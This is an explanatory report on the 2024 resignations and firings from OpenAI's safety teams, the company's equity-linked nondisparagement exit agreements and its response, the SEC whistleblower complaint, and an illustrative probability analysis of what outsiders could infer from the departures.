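# What the 2024 OpenAI safety resignations revealed about the lab

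## Who left OpenAI's safety teams in 2024, and what reasons did they give?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in late 2015. It later added a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit's board, because donations couldn't cover the computers it wanted. Its stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and its charter commits it to doing so in a way that benefits everyone. During 2024, many of the employees responsible for making that technology safe left. Both leaders of the company's best-known safety team resigned on the same day in May. Within the week, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise it, under threat of losing equity they had already earned.

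OpenAI had created that team, Superalignment, in July 2023 to find a way to make AI systems do what people intend even when the systems are much smarter than people. The company admitted in its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), that it had no solution. The usual way to make a chatbot behave is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they rate highly. This works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an early member of the team, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the example of a model that produces a million lines of complex code that no rater can follow. The team planned to build an automated researcher roughly as able as a human one, then use vast computing power to have it work on the problem. OpenAI set a deadline of four years and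 pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Several insiders say it never kept that pledge. Safety work on current products such as ChatGPT was separate.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend), led the team. Sutskever also sat on the nonprofit's board, and four months after the announcement he helped to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" and chose Sutskever to give him the news, as Kahn reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). Gizmodo reports that 738 of 770 employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return. Sutskever signed it too, saying he deeply regretted his part in the firing. Altman was back within days. Sutskever and several other directors who had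 voted against Altman left the board, and a law firm that later reviewed the affair cleared Altman, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*.

Sutskever kept his job but never came back to work. According to some reports, he ran Superalignment remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work after November. So in practice, the team had one leader for its last six months.

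### Resignations and firings, February to May 2024

William Saunders resigned on 15 February. He had worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years and managed a group of four who tried to work out what the internal parts of a language model do.

In April OpenAI fired two researchers, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Information broke the story in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, relying on one person with knowledge of the matter, and could not establish what the two had leaked. Izmailov was working on reasoning by then, though he had also spent time on the safety team.

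Aschenbrenner gave his account in the Patel interview in June. He had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, and HR gave him a formal warning for it. He said the alleged leak was a document about safety and security preparations that he had shared with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, a timeline he considered already public. He also said the company told him explicitly that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again.

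OpenAI did not answer Transformer's questions. In July a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told *The New York Times* that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that raising them "did not lead to his separation" (reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024). Aschenbrenner and OpenAI contradict each other about the memo, but two other people supported his account of the breach itself. They told the *Times* that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and that executives told the staff but not the public or the FBI.

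Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance (how companies and states should make decisions about AI), resigned in the same month. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, so he was freer than most to explain why he left.

On 14 May, the day after OpenAI released its model GPT-4o, Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and within hours Leike posted two words, "I resigned", as Hetzner reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (2024). Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, had given notice a few hours before she heard about either departure. When she went public the following week, in a thread that Business Insider covered in *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024), she stressed that she had decided independently.

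Lists of "safety departures" include several people who perhaps should not be on them, chiefly Cullen O'Keefe. Lawfare places him on the governance team with Kokotajlo and The Decoder calls him a safety researcher, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz left him out of his tally in *OpenAI: Exodus* because O'Keefe worked in policy and law. O'Keefe later directed research at the Institute for Law & AI. The heads of OpenAI's nonprofit initiatives and of social impact, and its vice president for people, also left that spring, but none of them had a safety job.

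Several of the people who left may not have signed the November 2023 staff letter calling for the board to resign. Gizmodo did not find Leike, Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo or O'Keefe in a copy of the letter, but that copy had only 702 names, so some of them may have signed later. Aschenbrenner did refuse to sign. He agreed that the board should go, but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace it.

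### August to December 2024

Departures continued through the summer. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) named eight more people who had left: John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Schulman was the biggest loss, since he was a co-founder and had taken over Leike's role in May, about three months before he left. He moved to Anthropic, a rival lab, to focus on alignment, and wrote that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not why he left.

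Miles Brundage, the senior figure on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October, and OpenAI closed the team when he left. The team's job was to help the company and the world prepare for AGI, and Brundage had written of "gaps" in readiness. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported his exit alongside a former researcher's unrelated allegation that OpenAI had broken copyright law in training its models. Rosie Campbell, who had joined in 2021 and worked closely with Brundage on policy research, left soon afterwards. According to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*, she cited changes in the workplace culture and in her ability to do the safety work she thought most fundamental.

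### The stated reasons, side by side

Leike gave the fullest explanation, in a thread on X on 17 May. He said he had disagreed with the leadership over the company's "core priorities" for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He thought much more of the company's effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, robustness against attack, alignment and effects on society. He doubted that OpenAI was on course to get these right. Most of these areas concern models only a step or two beyond those of 2024, so Leike was defending more than his own team's long-range research.

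He then said that over the previous few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes short of computing power. Finally, he said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a line that made headlines, including *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He dated this decline to "the past years", so in his view it began before the shortage of computing power and the board dispute.

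Of Leike's points, an outsider could check only the one about computing power. Five of Kahn's sources agreed with him about the shortage and said it grew worse after November 2023; another said it had been a problem from the start. Leike's other points are a senior insider's judgement. He did not name a model he thought unsafe or a rule anyone had broken, and, as Mowshowitz noticed, he did not mention Altman.

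Kokotajlo told Vox that he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly ...". In a longer statement on 4 June, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #8*, he explained that he had joined in the hope that spending on safety research would grow as the models became more capable, but "OpenAI never made this pivot". He had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety". By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. Kokotajlo later told Goldman that he was already thinking of leaving before the board dispute, and that the removal of three safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal". Leike described much the same neglect, but he ended his thread by telling his old colleagues that they could still "ship" the cultural change that was needed, which Kokotajlo no longer expected.

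Krueger said she shared Sutskever and Leike's concerns. She was also concerned about how the company made decisions, whether it documented them and enforced its own policies, and how its technology would affect inequality, rights and the environment. She warned against treating these concerns as narrow or speculative, and against letting companies divide their critics.

It is odd that Krueger put Sutskever's name there, because Sutskever had voiced no concerns in public. In his farewell, he called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous", said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman and the other leaders, and said he was leaving for a new project that meant a lot to him personally. Taken at face value, the farewell contains no safety complaint, though he was far more critical of Altman in later testimony.

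Saunders said almost nothing at first. He announced his exit in a short forum post that listed his work and his resignation date. When a reader asked what had prompted him to post just then, he replied "No comment." Many people took this as a refusal to say why he had quit, and it was close to one, although the reader had asked about the timing of the post. In May, before he had publicly given any reasons, Business Insider wrote that he had left for reasons similar to Kokotajlo's, which turned out to be about right. He later said that he had not wanted to work for "the Titanic of AI", a remark that Tangermann quotes in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. In September, Saunders (2024) told a US Senate committee that he had lost faith in AI companies to make responsible decisions about AGI by themselves. In the summer of 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary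 Marcus spoke to three people who had left since the board dispute, as he reports in *What former employees of OpenAI are worried about*. All three described broken promises and lost faith in Altman, but only Saunders agreed to go on the record.

### How large a share of the safety staff left

In May, Mowshowitz listed seven safety researchers who had left OpenAI within six months: Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Saunders, Kokotajlo and Ryan Lowe. Lowe had said little in public beyond praising Leike. Mowshowitz compared the list with an estimate, from an interview with Leike half a year earlier, that the Superalignment team had about 20 people. Kokotajlo and Lowe were not on that team, so the list shows that it lost about a quarter of its members, not the third that seven names might suggest. That quarter includes Izmailov, who had moved to other work.

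The team size of 20 was probably out of date as well. Kahn reports that about 25 people remained when OpenAI closed the team, so the five who left were about one in six of roughly 30 members. That share is much less dramatic, but two of the five led the team. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was also the only member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for computing power.

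Vox's count, which The Decoder repeats, is also seven, but includes O'Keefe instead of Lowe. Together, the two lists contain eight names, which fits Kahn's own figure of at least six researchers from different teams in addition to the two leaders.

In August, Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left, so nearly half had gone. These figures cover the whole company, not just Superalignment, so they aren't directly comparable with the May counts. They were also his own estimate, made four months after he had left. He did not claim to know everyone's reasons, and he saw no organised walkout: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

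OpenAI first gave Goldman no comment. A day later, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of building "the most capable and safest AI systems" and promised to keep engaging with governments and civil society. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor disputed Kokotajlo's numbers. OpenAI had given *The New York Times* nearly the same statement in June, in response to an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for protection when they warn about risks.

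### OpenAI's answer to Leike

Altman replied quickly to Leike's thread, thanking him for his work and agreeing that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". He said the company was committed to doing it and promised a longer post within a couple of days. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published that post the next morning and signed it for himself and Altman.

Brockman and Altman defended the company's record in general terms. They said OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks of AGI, called early for international governance, worked hard to release its GPT-4 model safely, and in 2023 adopted a Preparedness Framework, its procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities. They expected the future to be harder than the past, and wrote that it would be acceptable if meeting their safety bar delayed releases, which was the closest they came to addressing the charge about shiny products. Kahn read the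 statement as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on much stronger future ones. This reading has some merit, but Brockman and Altman also promised research "targeting different timescales" and named scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI, which had been one of Superalignment's main topics.

In their statement, Brockman and Altman did not mention the shortage of computing power or say why the team had to close. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of the company, found nothing new in it. Timothy Lee, a journalist who does not worry about existential risk, asked some of the best questions, which Brockman and Altman did not answer. He wanted to know whether Altman had decided that AI was not dangerous after all, or thought that the team had the wrong approach or was badly managed, and whether its resources would go to a new effort.

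After Leike's exit, OpenAI told the remaining members of the team that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them within the company. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams and had begun doing so "weeks ago", as Axios reported in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If that is accurate, the break-up was under way before either leader resigned and may have been one of the reasons they left. Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across their companies, arguing that safety work should not be isolated in one team. Critics replied that only a dedicated team can be sure of getting resources and a say in decisions.

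The Decoder reported that Schulman took over Leike's role and that Superalignment's agenda became part of OpenAI's general safety research. Kokotajlo, who had little reason to flatter the company, told Goldman in August that some former members of the team had moved to other groups where they could continue similar projects.

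## How did the exit agreements keep leavers quiet, and what did OpenAI do when they were exposed?

On 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation, Vox reported one reason so few other former employees had explained theirs. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) describes the exit agreement OpenAI asked leavers to sign, which Piper had seen. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars. On 22 May, Vox published a second story, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, about how OpenAI had got people to sign and which executives had signed the paperwork.

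### From the joining papers to the exit agreement

OpenAI paid its staff largely in profit participation units (PPUs), a form of equity that gives the holder a claim on the company's future profits. The units vest, which means that employees earn them in stages by staying. Someone who leaves a technology company normally gives up whatever has not vested and keeps the rest, and people in the industry think of vested equity much like salary they have already received. But because OpenAI was a private company, leavers could not sell their units on a stock market and had to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organised about once a year.

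OpenAI's joining papers required employees to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, or their vested units would fall to zero. Few employees gave this requirement much thought, and they had little reason to. Many employers ask for a general release, which is usually a document in which the two sides give up legal claims against each other.

The release that OpenAI actually sent was much broader. Besides the waiver of claims, it contained several terms that were not in the joining papers. A nondisparagement clause with no end date covered even criticism based on public information, and a confidentiality clause covered the release itself. The release also required disputes to go to arbitration instead of court, banned soliciting (usually, luring away a company's staff or customers) and included a vague promise not to interfere with OpenAI's business.

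In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days to sign the exit papers, even though the joining papers allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". A second employee asked for two more weeks, and the company answered that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and that it was "just doing things by the book". OpenAI did give more time to people who kept pushing, but people couldn't have known that from the first email, and most signed.

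After one leaver declined to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling units and said instead that without a signature, the leaver would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". This threat was cleverer because OpenAI could carry it out and still truthfully say that it had never cancelled anyone's equity. The leaver would hold units worth a fortune on paper but have no way to sell them.

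The secrecy clause made it easier for OpenAI to do the same to the next person who left. People who had signed could not mention the agreement, so their colleagues learned what was in it only when they too resigned. They then had a few days to decide whether to sign, and no one to discuss it with who had been through the same thing.

### Was this normal?

Parts of OpenAI's exit agreements were common in the industry. Technology companies routinely ask staff to sign nondisclosure agreements, which protect particular secrets and leave people free to say what they think of the company. Nondisparagement clauses are also common when people leave, but companies usually offer extra severance pay in return. OpenAI offered leavers only what they had already earned. IT Brew (2024) singled out the link to vested equity as unusual even in Silicon Valley, and the California employment lawyer Chambord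 Benton-Hayes told Vox that threatening to take such equity back was "egregious and unusual".

The best defence of OpenAI came from a corporate lawyer who drafts such agreements and who commented before reading Vox's second story. The lawyer argued that anyone who accepts equity should expect a nondisparagement clause, and that people who sign contracts without legal advice are responsible for the result. But the lawyer objected to how OpenAI imposed the clause. The seven-day deadline was far too short, when about 21 days is more typical, and it was unfair to use a "release of claims" to impose a secret, permanent ban on criticism.

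A court probably would not have upheld the agreement. IT Brew noted that the limits of such clauses are often unclear and that the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces much of US labour law, had severely restricted them. A lawyer who had read the press reports but not the contracts thought the agreement completely unenforceable. Under general principles of contract law, one side cannot impose new terms without giving the other something in return, and a promise not to confiscate someone's property gives them little. The lawyer warned that California statutes might change the analysis.

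None of this would have helped the researcher with a week to decide. To find out whether the clause was valid, someone had to defy a company then worth around $80 billion and risk losing most of their wealth.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to handle AGI responsibly, seems to have been the first person to refuse outright. He expected to lose his equity as a result. When a user on the forum LessWrong asked how much he had given up, he said the equity was hard to value but guessed that it had made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Another user, simeon_c, suggested that funders of AI safety work should reward him for refusing.

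He wrote that he refused in order to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", that he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say, and that media attention scared him a bit. Refusing didn't leave him entirely free to speak, because the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still applied.

Readers of the thread argued about whether Kokotajlo's sacrifice was worth it, given how much good he could have done with the money. One regular commenter thought it clearly was, because people who have signed such agreements should not hold leading positions in AI safety, least of all in policy. Another suggested that donors would do better to pay for a lawsuit, since a court ruling would help every former employee, not just one. A third assumed that Kokotajlo must mean unvested equity, which people lose anyway when they quit, but later added a correction calling OpenAI's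 terms "unusually brutal".

Kokotajlo kept his units in the end, though he couldn't have counted on that in April. Within about a week of the first Vox story, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed.

### Whose signatures were on the documents

Vox's second story reproduced several of the documents. One was a separation letter in which OpenAI told leavers that they had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter, along with Diane Yoon, the vice president for people, who had recently left. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the exit agreement.

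Altman signed the 10 April 2023 incorporation papers of the holding company that managed the equity, and all three signatures on the signature page were his. Under those papers, a leaver who did not sign a general release within 60 days would lose all vested units. The company could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and had the same discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. OpenAI therefore had three separate ways to hurt a former employee financially, and giving up one would have left it with the other two.

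### What OpenAI said, and how it fits the documents

OpenAI did not comment before the first story ran. Afterwards, a spokesperson sent Piper a statement that the company had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to OpenAI told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked about that, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

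The spokesperson's claim about the past may well be true, and Vox reported no cases of cancelled units. But it is weak evidence of restraint, because almost everyone had signed, which left OpenAI no reason to cancel their units. Even Kokotajlo's 60 days had not run out when the spokesperson wrote. The claim about the future is harder to reconcile with the documents, because OpenAI had been telling leavers in writing that they needed to sign to keep their units. Either those letters misdescribed the company's policy, or the policy changed after Vox published.

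In his own response on X on 18 May, Altman repeated that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling it, which he said should never have been there. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, and wrote: "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said the team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee worried about an old agreement they had signed could contact him. A reader of the LessWrong thread noticed that this offer didn't cover Kokotajlo, who had signed nothing.

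The incorporation papers came out four days later. Gizmodo took them as a sign that Altman had known after all. I think that goes slightly too far. The papers prove that he approved the terms, but chief executives do sign long documents they have not read closely. Nor is it very convincing to argue, as some of his defenders did, that he was too shrewd to agree to terms that were bound to cause a scandal. According to Kwon, the provision dated from 2019, so it had been in use for years without a scandal when Altman signed in 2023. The clause was also odd enough that somebody must have asked for it. Vox asked OpenAI how it could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge. Kwon did not answer the question. He replied that the company was sorry for the distress it had caused and was working to fix the problem.

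OpenAI's account of when it noticed the problem is also shaky. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Kwon wrote that the team "did catch this ~month ago", around mid-April, and that the delay was his fault. In another version, the company noticed in February and began revising the documents in April. Lightcap's signature appears on an exit agreement dated 29 April that still had the old terms. By then, OpenAI would have known about the problem for about two weeks by Kwon's account and at least two months by the other. Redrafting a contract can take a while, but OpenAI could have immediately told the people who handle departures to stop warning leavers about their equity. They were still giving those warnings that spring.

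### The releases of May 2024

Altman and other executives answered staff questions about the agreements at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). By the next day OpenAI had removed the nondisparagement wording from its standard exit contract and was writing to former employees. The message, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), promised that the company "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed. OpenAI also told former staff that it did not intend to enforce the nondisparagement and nonsolicitation terms, and said publicly that it was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now.

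The message went much further than Altman's post because former employees no longer had to ask him individually to be released. Several confirmed publicly that they had received it.

The release did not cover everyone, though. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. The company made an exception for anyone whose nondisparagement clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them, but it did not name these people. Those with enough leverage to negotiate such a deal were probably senior, so the exception may have applied to some of the people outsiders most wanted to hear from.

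Critics also doubted that the message bound the company. OpenAI had told people what it intended but had not signed new contracts with them, so a later management could in theory change course. The message also did not address a clause that let OpenAI buy units back at "fair market value", which the company officially put at zero.

OpenAI's biggest omission concerned tender offers. Vox asked whether the company had used them, or planned to use them, to shut out former employees who had not signed. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. The reply did not address people who had not signed, and it was incomplete even about those who had changed jobs. Fortune (2024) later reported that earlier tender offers had made it harder for former employees to take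 part and had penalised those who joined competitors. Both statements can be true only if the penalty affected something other than price, such as the amount a person could sell.

OpenAI closed most of this gap in June, when it told employees that current and former staff could take part equally in its annual tender offers. The sale that SoftBank funded at the end of the year followed the looser rules. Fortune pointed out that even Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, former OpenAI employees who held senior posts at its rival Anthropic, might be able to sell any units they still owned.

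Former employees still depend on OpenAI for when they can sell their shares. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) spoke to a researcher named Ho who had just left OpenAI to start a company. His vested equity was still locked up, made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth and was causing him some stress. OpenAI held another tender offer the following month, this time buying the shares itself at a valuation of $852 billion, CTech reported. A stock market listing would let people sell without the company's help. OpenAI had confidentially filed for one in June but was reportedly considering delaying it.

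### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI's changes in May concerned what former employees could say in public. That summer, whistleblowers raised the separate question of whether the company's agreements stopped people from going to the government. They filed a formal complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, then sent a letter to its chairman, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. *The Washington Post* broke the story on 13 July after getting the complaint from a source in Congress, according to *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto.

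The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI made employees get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up any government reward for reporting wrongdoing (Law360, *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*, 2024). If that is right, these terms were worse than the ban on criticism. An employee who reports a crime to a regulator is not trying to embarrass anyone in public, and requiring the employee to ask the company's permission first more or less defeats the purpose of reporting.

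Senators quickly questioned OpenAI about the agreements. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, said in a statement to reporters that OpenAI's policies appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. He also wrote to OpenAI that he was worried its employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements stifled legally protected reports to regulators. Other senators asked Altman about the same agreements in a broader letter on safety and security, according to Whistleblower Network News.

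Reports to the government are a narrow exception, however. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI explains that whistleblowers in California are legally protected from being fired when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company. They generally have no such protection when they go to the press or a private group, and Bullock thinks they probably shouldn't when the group is an outside AI safety organisation. The releases of May 2024 did not change this, because they left the confidentiality terms that people accept on joining in place. Former employees could now criticise OpenAI without risking their equity, but they still could not safely publish internal documents that might support their criticism.

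## What could an outsider infer from the departures at the time?

In his post of 20 May 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz counted seven departures and made the most detailed attempt at the time to draw conclusions from them and from the exit agreements. He thought the departures were a bad sign about how OpenAI would handle AGI.

### Mowshowitz's argument

The argument starts from the idea of a costly signal, an act that is informative because people who didn't mean it wouldn't make the sacrifice it requires. Resigning is a stronger signal than complaining because a safety researcher who leaves OpenAI gives up unvested equity, close colleagues and any say in how the company builds its models. Mowshowitz thought people were reacting mainly to how many of the top safety staff had made this sacrifice, and much less to their cryptic farewells.

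How much people gave up by leaving varied a lot, though. Leike called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done. Sutskever, as one commenter pointed out, could raise money for anything he liked and would have more freedom outside. Aschenbrenner and Izmailov did not choose to give up anything, since OpenAI fired them. Their dismissals may be evidence of how the company treated safety staff, but they don't show what either man was willing to give up.

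Mowshowitz conceded that the exits of Sutskever and Leike alone "could be chalked up to personal fallout" from the board dispute, or that Sutskever might have left for an exciting project and taken Leike with him. The wider pattern of departures is harder to explain that way. Other safety staff had been leaving for months, and Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, noted that this was the second generation of safety leaders OpenAI had lost. Several of the first generation had left to found Anthropic years before the board dispute.

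Mowshowitz's argument is weak where he puts a number on this older pattern. He asked three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Advanced) to rank the ten past or current employees who had mattered most to AGI safety at OpenAI. On average, more than 70% of them had left, including the top five on every list, and he called this "enemy action". But a chatbot asked for important people will tend to name famous ones, and some of these people are famous partly for what they did after leaving. Claude Opus ranked Altman ninth. The lists also went back to the company's founding, and after eight years, many prominent people at any technology company will have left.

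To show that safety staff were leaving unusually fast, he needed the same figure for another group, such as the safety staff at Google DeepMind or the other researchers at OpenAI. A reader tried something like the second comparison by asking GPT-4o about work on capabilities instead of safety. Six of the ten people it named had left, compared with seven or eight on each of the safety lists, which is too small a difference to be much evidence that safety staff were leaving faster.

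Mowshowitz argued that once Vox had reported on OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees' silence no longer reassured outsiders. Before then, it was reasonable to think that more of them would have spoken up if something were badly wrong at the company. He also took the agreements as evidence that OpenAI was intent on suppressing criticism, and wondered what it was so keen to hide.

Piper looked for other major companies that tied exit agreements to equity and found only TikTok. But the agreements are poor evidence that OpenAI was hiding a particular secret, because it had used them since 2019, long before Superalignment existed, and presented them to departing staff as routine. They are better evidence of how the leadership treated critics than of how it treated safety.

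### Other readings of the same exits

Mowshowitz also collected views from people who disagreed with him or agreed for different reasons. Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Tezos, thought the default explanation was a shift in culture and priorities that left safety teams without new staff or chips. He did not think OpenAI was about to release a catastrophically dangerous model. Breitman had low confidence that he was right, but high confidence that an outsider could not make a much better guess. He made his guess before Leike complained of a shortage of computing power, so he deserves some credit for the prediction.

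In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) he suspected that the others who had left shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

A commenter who posts as Gallabytes was pleased that the resources would go elsewhere, because he thought Superalignment's research programme was poor. He singled out weak-to-strong generalization, in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and test whether it outperforms the weaker one. The weak model stands in for humans supervising something smarter than themselves. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI's approach would fail for very advanced models, but he expected such techniques to be useful for GPT-5, so he thought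 cutting the work was also a bad business decision.

Whether Gallabytes was right to be pleased depends on where the team's resources went. If OpenAI gave them to a better long-term safety project, closing the team was an ordinary research decision, but nobody outside the company could check this in May. The team had been short of computing power for months before it closed, which looks more like neglect than a decision to back a better idea.

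Another commenter, Mason, argued that people who thought their company was about to destroy humanity would break their agreements, not just resign and post cryptic tweets. Mowshowitz partly agreed. He thought that leavers who knew of a specific, imminent danger would presumably have spoken out, unless they thought it would do no good. But he feared a slower problem, that OpenAI would be careless when AGI arrived. Even insiders did not know when that would be, so there was never an obvious time to give up everything. Mason's argument is a good answer to people who were asking what terrible thing Sutskever had seen, but it does little to rebut Breitman's explanation.

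Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment, thought the resignations were good news. He had come to see Superalignment as "safety-washing", meaning safety work done for show, and believed that its staff had no power to change the company's direction. He thought their exits did no harm and made this lack of power visible. In the LessWrong thread *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a reader asked how Ruthenis could have been so sure beforehand. Like most outsiders, the reader had only suspected this, so he still took the resignations as significant bad news.

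Commenters in the thread also suggested more mundane explanations, such as a better job offer or a technical founder losing out to the business side as the product succeeded. Some drew inferences from the timing. They suggested that the six months between the board dispute and the exits might have been a notice period. The exits also came one day after the GPT-4o release, which might have meant that Sutskever had waited to see it finished or that OpenAI wanted to bury the news. Because the timing fits several explanations, it does little to show which is right.

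### Putting numbers on the departures

One way to compare these readings is with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. The calculation below is illustrative, and most of its inputs are invented. The turnover rate of 15% a year has some basis in *Turnover Contagion* (Felps, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009), which recorded voluntary turnover of 15.4% a year at a hospitality company and 12.9% at a bank.

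Suppose Superalignment had 20 members, each with a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, or about 7.5% in six months. If they all decided independently, the chance of five or more leaving within six months would be about 1.4%.

An outsider could compare three explanations: safety had lost priority at OpenAI, the exits were fallout from the board dispute, or they were ordinary turnover. Suppose these have starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the probabilities of a wave of exits this large under each are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.014. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching likelihood gives 0.12, 0.12 and 0.0042, and dividing each result by their sum gives the updated probabilities. The outsider can then update again on Leike's stated reasons, using likelihoods of 0.5, 0.15 and 0.05.

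| Explanation | At the start | After the wave of exits | After Leike's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety lost priority | 30% | 49% | 77% |
| Fallout from the board dispute | 40% | 49% | 23% |
| Ordinary turnover | 30% | 2% | under 1% |

The wave of departures makes ordinary turnover very unlikely but leaves the other two explanations equally likely. Mowshowitz relied mostly on the number of departures, but in this example that number mainly rules out chance. Leike's thread makes one of the remaining explanations more likely than the other, so the result depends heavily on how far one trusts him. Someone who thinks the loser of a power struggle would quite likely blame the company's priorities anyway might raise the 0.15 to 0.3, which would put the first two explanations at 62% and 37%.

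The 1.4% figure is also sensitive to its assumptions. Two of the five exits were firings, but the 15% rate covers only people who quit. Ordinary turnover would produce three or more resignations 19% of the time, or 39% of the time if the team had about 30 members, as later reporting suggests.

Exits also aren't independent of each other. Felps and colleagues surveyed 8,663 employees in 1,037 departments of the hospitality company and recorded who quit over the next 18 months. People were more likely to quit if their coworkers had weak ties to the job and the area, even after the researchers allowed for each person's own ties, job satisfaction and commitment. At the bank, the researchers also measured job hunting, such as revising a résumé or going to interviews, and coworkers' job hunting largely accounted for the effect. *The turnover contagion process*, a later review, also finds abundant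 evidence that turnover leads to more turnover. Kokotajlo saw no coordinated walkout at OpenAI, but people can influence each other without coordinating, especially in a small team whose leader has stopped coming to work.

Outsiders also singled out this team after they knew what had happened to it. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, enough for 38 teams of 20. If each team had a 1.4% chance of losing five people in six months, the chance that at least one would do so was about 42%. This weakens the inference only partly, because Superalignment was OpenAI's most prominent safety project, and Mowshowitz said that a week earlier he would have named Sutskever and Leike as the two employees whose exits would worry him most.

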